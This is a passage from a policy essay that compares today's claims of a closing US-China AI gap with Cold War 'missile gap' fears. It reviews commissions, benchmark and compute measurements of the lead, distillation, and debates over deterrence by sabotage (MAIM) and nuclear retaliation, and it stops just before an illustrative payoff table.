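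Americans also drew different lessons from DeepSeek's R1. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said it showed that President Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks thought had hampered American companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for tighter controls on chip exports to slow China down. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* quotes his warning that DeepSeek answered to an authoritarian government that would be "far more unfettered" if it matched the United States in AI.

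### The commission that revived the phrase

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. The commission's *Final Report Executive Summary*, published in March 2021, borrowed the language of the 1970s when it said that AI was "expanding the window of vulnerability the United States has already entered". The commission thought that within ten years China could overtake the United States in AI and American forces could lose their technical advantage.

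Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was his vice chair. The other thirteen members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021) points out that their companies competed for Pentagon contracts. Five months after his appointment, Schmidt invested in a start-up that used AI in logistics, according to a CNBC investigation that Newsio (2022) reposted. CNBC found no sign that he broke ethics rules.

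The conflict of interest was more direct than on the Gaither panel, because several commissioners ran companies that would sell what they recommended. Congress would have struggled to avoid this, since those companies employed many of the people who understood the technology.

The commission's evidence was vaguer than that of the Gaither panel, which at least used estimates of missile numbers. The commission's executive summary does not measure the American lead. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". The forecast that China would take the lead was conditional, much like the Gaither panel's projections, and applied only "if current trends do not change".

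The commissioners said the armed forces and intelligence agencies had to be ready to use AI widely by 2025. They asked the government to double civilian spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies spending of about $1 billion in 2021. Schmidt and Work wanted perhaps $35 billion more for chip factories and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow.

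The government adopted the proposals on chips more fully than the others. In 2022 Congress provided $39 billion to subsidise chip factories, and in October that year the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. According to Transformer, Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, was among the officials behind those controls. Civilian research spending stayed far below $32 billion. Schmidt and Work continued to argue their case through a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Schmidt still chaired it when it published *Offset X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025).

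Besides urging haste, the commission wanted the United States to declare that only people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. It also thought the United States could compete without ending joint research or cutting off all trade in technology, as Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission went further and recommended in its annual report that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The commission is a standing body of twelve members appointed by congressional leaders. It wanted the government to offer long-term contracts to AI and data-centre companies and to give the work the highest priority for defence supplies. It did not propose a deadline or a budget.

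They described Chinese progress in AI, but offered little evidence that the Chinese government had an AGI programme for the United States to race against. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI had already told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who promoted the 2024 proposal most publicly, was an adviser to the head of Palantir, a company that sells AI software to armed forces. He later became an under secretary of state.

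Trump did not adopt the proposal in that form. In November 2025 he ordered the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission is meant to apply AI to scientific research using government data and computers.

| | Gaither panel, 1957 | AI commission, 2021 | US-China commission, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Outside experts, some from arms companies | Technology executives, former officials and academics | Congressional appointees |
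| Evidence | Intelligence estimates and earlier studies | General judgements of Chinese progress | Chinese progress in AI, but little about AGI |
| Deadline | 1959 | 2025 | None |
| Main request | $44 billion over five years | $32 billion a year for research by 2026, and about $35 billion for chip factories | A national AGI programme, with no sum |
| Adoption | Roughly half by value | Chip subsidies and export controls, but not the research money | A narrower programme for science |

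### Why being first might matter

The commissioners wrote in 2021 that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, developed this idea much more fully in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. AI systems become good enough to do AI research themselves.
2. The leading country runs millions of copies of them, and progress becomes many times faster.
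3. A lead of a few months then amounts to years of ordinary progress.
4. The leader turns this into weapons, cyberattacks and economic growth that its rival cannot match.
5. It uses them to stop the rival from ever catching up.

Suppose automated research makes progress ten times faster. A country that is six months ahead then has a lead equal to five years of progress at the old rate. But a rival on the same path reaches the same point six months later. Faster progress widens the gap but doesn't make it permanent, so a lasting advantage depends on what the leader does in those six months.

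Against a nuclear power, the leader would also have to overcome the threat of retaliation. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligent systems might make this possible, for example by locating submarines or improving missile defences. He cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which American forces with a technological lead of a few decades quickly defeated a large Iraqi army, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner wanted a large lead partly for safety, because a country that is two years ahead can slow down at a dangerous point, which a country only two months ahead may not risk. He also stood to profit, since shortly after publishing the essay he started an investment fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in companies that would gain from the build-up he recommended.

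Critics dispute different parts of the argument. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, doubt that being first will prove decisive, because advanced models are becoming easier for others to obtain. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of months gives little military advantage when armed forces take years to adopt new technology. James Lewis, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, complains that people assume better software brings greater national power without considering the many steps between.

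These objections fit the AI of the early 2020s well. They are weaker against Aschenbrenner's first two steps, because an army that now takes years to adopt a tool might do so much sooner if AI systems did much of the work. Nobody has yet seen a country turn automated research into a military advantage over a nuclear rival, so neither side can settle the matter from experience.

### What American officials say

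The Biden administration's senior officials worried that China would reach AGI first. The Trump administration still spoke of a race, but its members disagreed about what winning meant. In July 2025 Trump declared that "America is going to win it", and his AI Action Plan opened by describing a race for global dominance. But Sriram Krishnan, one of his AI advisers, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks defined winning as having 80 per cent of the world use American technology.

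The two definitions of winning call for opposite policies on chips. A government that fears a Chinese AGI should keep advanced chips away from China, while one that wants the world to depend on American products has a reason to sell them there. Sacks preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips. Nvidia, which makes those chips, also argued that America wins by sharing its technology. In May 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, accompanied Trump to a summit in Beijing.

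In a January 2026 strategy for the Pentagon, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than deploying AI that did not behave exactly as intended.

Some former officials have made all three claims together. In *AI isn't the future of our national security. It's the present*, Dunford, Townsend and Morell call the American margin "razor thin" and write that countries that move decisively now will lock in advantages that grow over time. Joseph Dunford is a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Michael Morell is a former acting director of the CIA.

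Companies have used talk of a race for many purposes. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, when he faced calls for privacy rules, and opponents of a California AI safety bill said in 2024 that it would let China take the lead. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Self-interest is a reason to check these claims carefully, but it does not make them false, just as it did not make the Army's and Navy's missile estimates false.

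### Do Chinese leaders see a race to AGI?

China's published plans say little about AGI. The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025, is mainly about spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. It aims for new AI devices and software agents to reach 90 per cent adoption by 2030 and, according to Transformer, does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That phrase is ambiguous, because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

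Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks Chinese leaders treat AI as a tool for meeting their economic, political and social goals over the next few years. He and other specialists find no sign that the government has concentrated the country's computing power in one programme, which a state-led attempt at AGI would probably require.

Published plans are limited evidence, since a government would not announce a secret programme, just as Stalin's did not. China also has companies that openly want to build AGI, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, though they have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese leaders do see a wider contest. A presentation on the website of NBER, an American economics research organisation, quotes Xi Jinping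 as calling science and technology "the main battleground of global power rivalry".

Export controls may explain some of China's restraint. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, says spreading existing AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry but fewer advanced chips. If so, China might change course once it had enough chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money.

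American officials usually justify the export controls by the danger of Chinese military use, but Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back. The AI commission had wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. In September 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies. After the United States imposed the controls that October, China's foreign ministry accused it of abusing export rules to preserve its technological dominance. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China must become self-reliant in AI, including its chips and basic software. The controls resemble an arms freeze that binds only the country that is behind, which therefore has every reason to escape it.

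American talk of a race also affects Chinese politics. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said the first line of Trump's Action Plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

### The sceptics

Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general who had led the Pentagon's two main AI organisations, rejected the idea that the United States had already lost. In his *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan* (2023), he told senators that the Chinese army had similar trouble putting AI into wide use. He warned that exaggerated claims and uncertainty about each other's military AI were feeding mutual suspicion and could lead both countries to rush out untested systems. The United States had made the same kind of mistake over Soviet bombers and missiles. His remedies included regularly comparing the two countries' actual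 capabilities and holding talks that involved people with practical experience of military AI.

But Shanahan was only partly sceptical. He thought adopting AI quickly might bring decisive advantages, and said the United States could not risk slowing down. By 2025 he was a senior adviser to Schmidt's think tank.

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl were more doubtful that a gap existed. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2022, they compared warnings of an "AI gap" to the missile gap and the race with Germany for the atomic bomb. They argued that the United States and its allies still dominated chips, influential research and talent, and that more than 85 per cent of Chinese doctoral students in the United States stayed there. They also cited the AI researcher Missy Cummings's point that a country can easily fake progress in AI and so provoke its rivals into chasing something unachievable.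 Khrushchev had done this with missiles. Their evidence of an American lead predates ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1, but their advice to gather better intelligence before racing does not depend on that evidence.

Christopher Mouton made a related point in RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023). The title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which an American general facing nuclear war worries that the Soviet Union will have better mine shafts to hide in. Mouton does not think an AI gap is that absurd, but he wants officials to work out which gaps would affect national security instead of responding to all of them.

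Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, and Jim Mitre accept that the American lead in the best models is narrow and fragile, but deny that there is a single race. They describe contests to invent AI, to use it in national security, to spread it through the economy and to supply it to other countries, as well as a race to the bottom on safety that both sides should avoid. The United States could reach AGI first and still lose the wider competition. They add that the Pentagon still struggles to adopt AI, so it apparently did not achieve the readiness that the commission wanted by 2025. Their account is more realistic than one with a single race, but a government that believes in several races can also fear a closing window in each.

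*America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) argues that having the best models matters less than using AI widely, and that China may be years ahead in use. China installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, and in one survey 72 per cent of Chinese people trusted AI, against 32 per cent in the United States and other Western democracies. Robots and automated ports are a loose measure of progress in AI, though, and the paper arguably replaces a gap in models with a gap in use. Unlike most people who warn of a gap, Klaassen and McDonald want stricter testing and protection for workers, so that the public will accept the technology.

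| Speaker | Is the lead shrinking? | Would losing it be decisive? | Is haste the remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some limits and cooperation |
| Aschenbrenner | It could disappear | Yes | Yes, partly to gain time for safety |
| Sacks | The race is close | Yes, through market share | Yes, with fewer rules |
| Dunford and colleagues | Yes | Yes, permanently | Yes |
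| Shanahan | The race is not lost | Perhaps | Faster adoption, with testing and talks |
| Belfield and Ruhl | Not enough to justify panic | Left open | No, better intelligence first |
| Kahl and Mitre | Yes | Doubtful for the best models alone | Partly, with limited cooperation |
| Klaassen and McDonald | China may lead in use | Only in widespread use | No, public trust first |
| Lewis | The United States leads on balance | No | Faster research, without trying to trip China |

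Even the claim that the lead is shrinking is harder to check than similar claims were during the Cold War. Analysts could count battleships, bombers and missiles once they could see them. Lewis points out that AI can be measured in dozens of ways, from research spending to business adoption, and that speakers can support whatever story they prefer by choosing carefully among them.

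## How large is the American lead over China in AI?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese AI models four to eight months behind the best American ones. But Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*, an annual survey of the field, presented as a headline finding that the performance gap "has effectively closed". Much of the disagreement comes from using different tests and different methods of converting scores into a gap.

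### The newest measurements

Researchers measure the lead with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as solving mathematics problems or fixing faulty programs. To express the lead in months, they find the American model that scored about as well as a new Chinese one and count the time between the two releases.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the top of that index was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch AI also found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind closed models, which people can use only through the developer.

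In April 2026 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on mathematics, science, software, abstract reasoning and cyberattacks, and found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old (CAISI, 2026). In June the Beijing company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in cyber skills to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

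Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only on cyber tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. The lag was no shorter in October, when Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, Zhipu's successor to GLM-5.2. Epoch's *Open-weight models* lists GLM-5.3 as six to seven months behind on cyber.

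| Tester | Period | Follower | Leader | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–25 | Chinese models | American models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Open models | Closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | American models | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | American models | 6 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | Closed models | 4–7 months |
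| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber only | Closed models | 6–7 months |

Estimates from the end of the year are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American lead at six and a half months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* forecasts that the gap may grow to nine months.

### Percentages, points and months

Stanford put the gap at 2.7 per cent. The Next Web (2026) gives the ratings behind this figure, which come from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503, and Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, from the Chinese company ByteDance, was rated 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7 per cent of the lower rating.

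But Arena's ratings have no natural zero. If the site subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the 2.7 per cent gap would become 8 per cent even though neither model had changed. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time, which is a more useful measure. The 2.7 per cent also can't be compared with the gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points that The Next Web reports for 2023, because those are differences in benchmark scores.

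Other percentages have the same weakness. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent. The figure doesn't show whether the missing 3 per cent consists of trivial tasks or the hardest ones.

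Measuring the lead in months can also mislead, because it leaves out how far the leader has moved since passing the follower's current level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51. An American model had reached that score only 3.4 months earlier, but by the time GLM-5.2 matched it, Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. If progress speeds up, the same lag in months will mean a wider gap in ability.

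Epoch AI's four-month estimate also depends on a generous rule, which counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must score strictly higher, the lag rises to six months. Epoch AI also puts the gap at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

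The gap between open and closed models also differs from the gap between China and America. Epoch found that open models were only three months behind from 2023 to late 2025, while Chinese models were seven months behind over nearly the same period. This was partly because Meta, an American company, made some of the best open models in those years. By the spring of 2026 the leading open models were Chinese, so the two gaps had become more similar. They could diverge again if Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models openly.

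### The same two models on two tests

CAISI's results show that a large difference between two models on one test can disappear on another. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 96 per cent, or about 53 out of 55 problems, on PUMaC 2024, which is taken from a high-school mathematics competition. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps secret, requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent on it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent.

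CAISI's statistical method helps to explain this. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Under this formula, a given advantage in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. On PortBench, the odds were about 3.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5 and 0.8 to 1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the American model's odds were about 4.5 times as high. The ratio was almost the same on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where the scores were 79 and 46 per cent.

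DeepSeek V4 Pro solved about 53 of the mathematics problems and missed 2, which is odds of 26.5 to 1. If the same ratio held here, the other model's odds would be 4.5 times as high, and it would solve 54 or 55. The models would differ by only one or two problems, and luck could easily hide that difference. This calculation is rough because the models' relative strengths vary by subject, but it shows why scores bunch together near the top of an easy test.

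Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven American and Chinese models to build an online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), but building one cost $48.99 with Claude Fable 5 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. For a company that wants an online shop, the Chinese model may be the better choice. Because most of the models succeeded, the test can't show which country would do better at a task that few models can manage.

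The contrast was sharpest for Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July. El Financiero wrote that it practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 agreed that the headline scores suggested parity but doubted that they measured what matters. The British and American institutes then tested the model together. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in attacking the software inside the Chrome browser, leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. It did not gain full control in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20.

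### Tuned scores and hidden models

Developers choose which results to publish, and can train their models to do well on familiar tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was level with American models that were only two months old, rather than eight. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and some were secret, so DeepSeek could not have prepared for those. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks more widely and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

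SPAR (2026), a small research project, found that developers' own scores were on average five percentage points higher than independent ones, and that this difference was not significantly different between American and Chinese developers. It also found that the measured gap between the two countries varied nearly fivefold depending on the metric.

Independent testers can underestimate a model. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent when CAISI left out the instructions that Zhipu recommends. Outside testers may also run an open model through a hosting company that serves a degraded version. CAISI belongs to a government that is trying to hold back Chinese AI, and outsiders can't rerun its secret tests. But CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and reproduced some of their developers' published scores, and the British institute's cyber results are close to CAISI's.

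None of these testers can measure a model they haven't seen. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often withhold their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so it adds about two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate. This adjustment is one writer's judgement, and a secret Chinese model would lower the estimate.

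### Sixteen times the computing power

The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in scores. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

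A model's score depends only loosely on the computing power used to train it. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 120 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as DeepSeek used for V3.2, which came out five months later. On Epoch's index, Grok 4 scored 147.4 and V3.2 scored 146.5. The computation estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even a large error would leave a large difference in computation between the two models.

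IFP calculates from the past relationship between computing power and AI ability that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each would add a little over three months. On this estimate, China could double its computing power and still be well behind.

China also has trouble replacing American chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese chips are catching up in their specifications, but the software for programming them is unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Many have rented Western chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, but the United States made this harder in late 2026. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu delayed releases because it had less access to advanced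 chips. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips, so the restrictions may also be speeding up the search for a substitute.

### Why following is easier than leading

Distillation is one possible explanation for why Chinese companies are only about seven months behind if they have so much less computing power. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models, 13 million of them by MiniMax. In September it reported a campaign by Alibaba involving 151 million exchanges. These are a competitor's accusations, and several Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress.

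IFP estimates that distillation recovers about six and a half of the 13 months. ChinaTalk thinks the full benefit of following is larger, because a company that waits can also buy training data more cheaply and learn which research ideas worked. It compares this to a cyclist riding behind the leader to save energy.

This help would shrink as a company caught up with its rival, because it can't copy answers that no model has yet produced. China's close trailing position is therefore weak evidence that it is about to overtake the United States. But a follower that copies can also do original work. The Soviet Union copied the American atomic bomb, and it flew the first ICBM eight years after testing that copy.

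The estimate of six and a half months is also uncertain, because IFP had little evidence. Chinese companies might instead be getting more from each chip. ChinaTalk doubts this, since companies with more chips can run more experiments and American developers can adopt any technique that Chinese companies publish.

New defences against distillation may help settle the question. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data its copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If distillation matters as much as IFP believes, China's lag should grow unless the copiers get around these defences. They may well do so in programming, where customers can still see the code the model writes and the steps it takes.

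### Does the AI window pass the three checks?

China has not overtaken the United States in the broad independent tests of AI capability, and the American lead has not clearly shrunk. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months in 2023–25, and estimates from late 2026 are about the same. The British cyber tests showed the gap narrowing in the first half of 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 65 to 47 in late November. The gap was nine points in June, but the company has since changed its method, so these figures don't show that the lead doubled. They also don't support the idea that it was about to vanish.

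The consequence check depends on how much a lead of a few months is worth, which Aschenbrenner and his critics dispute. Cyberattacks come closest to a measured case. A country whose models can break into a browser has a real advantage over one whose models can't, but on current figures it would have about half a year to use that advantage or fix its own software.

Benchmarks measure what a model can do, so they can't be used for the intention check. They don't show whether Chinese leaders would use a lead to coerce the United States, or whether American leaders would use theirs against China.

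### What independent tests could settle

Better testing would use secret tasks, choose them before seeing any results, give every model the same budget and repeat the tests every few months. That would show whether the lag is shrinking on those tasks. Governments already have most of what they need to do this. A former American official, writing in Just Security, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that governments can publish in days. The United States also shares testing methods with nine other governments, and results that several of them had checked would be harder to dismiss as American advocacy.

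Unreleased models are harder to assess. Testers can download an open Chinese model, but they need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased one, and no foreign government can count on getting that permission in China. Computing power offers an indirect check, as construction workers did in Roland Inlow's argument about hidden Soviet missiles. A secret project to overtake the United States would probably need many advanced chips and the electricity to run them, but smuggling and rented data centres make those chips difficult to count.

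## Would a closing AI window lead to attack, racing or restraint?

A government that expected to lose the AI race for good could sabotage its rival, speed up its own work, seek an agreement, or protect itself and wait. Most of the evidence about which option it would choose comes from arguments, mathematical models and exercises.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known argument about attack is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt had chaired the AI commission of 2018–21, and Alexandr Wang headed Scale AI at the time, which prepares training data for AI developers. The three define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to get it alone. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction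 (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* bases its argument on two dangers of racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), both set out briefly in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*. A state that races ahead may lose control of its AI, which would endanger every country. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate the others. Its rivals lose either way, so they have a reason to disable the project before it is finished, either by secretly spoiling a model's training or by physically attacking data centres. If every government expects this, none will try for a monopoly.

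*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, separates a prediction from a recommendation. The prediction is that China would sabotage an American project to avoid being disempowered, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The recommendation is that both countries should develop AI slowly and safely together, with the threat of sabotage keeping either from rushing ahead. A reader could accept the prediction and still think that relying on this threat is a dangerous way to keep the peace.

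In Debs and Monteiro's account of weapons programmes, a government may never need to attack a rival's programme if it can see the programme and credibly threaten to attack. MAIM resembles this account, but critics doubt that either condition would hold for AI.

### Detection, red lines and escalation

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that the threat is credible. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A defender of MAIM could answer that a saboteur needs only to delay the leading developer, perhaps by corrupting one important model. But that developer could start again with better security, just as Robert Johnson expected China to rebuild its nuclear sites underground.

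The attacker would also have to know when to act. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but nobody agrees on what would count as the last safe moment before superintelligence. A government might start a war over an ordinary product if it acts too early, or find that its rival already has AI that can block the attack if it waits too long.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose a rival has a 1 per cent chance of being close to a decisive breakthrough in any month. An intelligence agency recognises nine in ten of the real cases, and wrongly raises the alarm in 5 per cent of the other months. Over 1,000 months, it would raise about 9 correct alarms and 50 false ones. A government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong more than four times in five.

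Escalation is the other worry. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five essays commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In one, the political scientist Karl Mueller points out that retaliating in kind may not deter a country that is losing the race. If both sides wreck each other's data centres, the country that was behind may end up better off. The victim would therefore have to threaten something worse, and the attacker may not believe the threat.

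Mueller thinks nuclear and conventional forces would probably deter a large attack on either country's AI industry. Small or deniable attacks are harder to deter, because the victim may not know whom to punish and would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war over a corrupted model. The attacks a government could most easily risk are therefore likely to do the least damage.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoia. Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither superpower could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to do so.

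These objections weaken the recommendation more than the prediction. Governments have repeatedly sabotaged or bombed other countries' nuclear programmes, so secret attacks on AI projects are plausible. But most of those targets had no nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both have them. Mueller adds that China may not want to attack, because it could let American companies make the expensive discoveries, steal or copy the results and then try to put them to use faster.

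### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

The case for sabotage depends on the claim that the first country to get superintelligence could dominate a nuclear power. James Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the commitment problem, disputes that claim in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that the country would have to be able to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. He thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible.

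A disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it. If an attacker had to destroy 200 weapons and had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, it would have only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. If AI raised the chance for each weapon to 99.9 per cent, the chance of destroying them all would be 82 per cent, which still leaves almost one chance in five that at least one would survive. The attacker would also have no reliable way to check the 99.9 per cent figure.

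The defender could also respond by using decoys, moving its weapons at random and cutting its command systems off from other networks. If the oceans became transparent, it could put missile submarines in large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. If missile defences became excellent, it could deliver bombs by other means. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

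Fearon uses North Korea to show how little economic growth might matter. The country has 7 per cent of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker country can win the auction if it cares more about what is at stake.

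If Fearon is right, the AI window fails the consequence check for a war of conquest between nuclear powers. His argument is strongest against a sudden, safe first strike, and less reassuring about the years in which a country would be adapting its forces. He limits his claim to well-prepared nuclear forces and accepts that trying to restore a threatened deterrent could be costly and dangerous. One countermeasure he discusses, hiding nuclear bombs in a rival's cities, could cause a crisis if the rival found them.

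Leaders may also believe that a disarming strike is possible when it technically isn't. Mueller and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote another of the essays, both warn that a government could attack because of such a belief. In the 1970s, a mistaken estimate of missile accuracy shaped American policy for a decade. Fearon considers a premeditated strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

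### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments don't know how far their rivals have got. A faster, more transparent race might shorten that period. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competition leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. He expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, which would leave little time to write careful rules.

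The Cold War supports Kreps on uncertainty but not on speed. Satellite photographs of Soviet bases ended the belief in a missile gap, while the American build-up had done nothing to settle whether the gap existed. Powell's condition implies that speed also makes bargaining harder. A fast race would be safer only if it also made each side's progress easier to see, but rivals who are hurrying have more reason to keep secrets.

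In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Economic growth is highest if both countries cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, each of which makes the competition more intense and less stable.

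The following payoffs are invented to illustrate the first game. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

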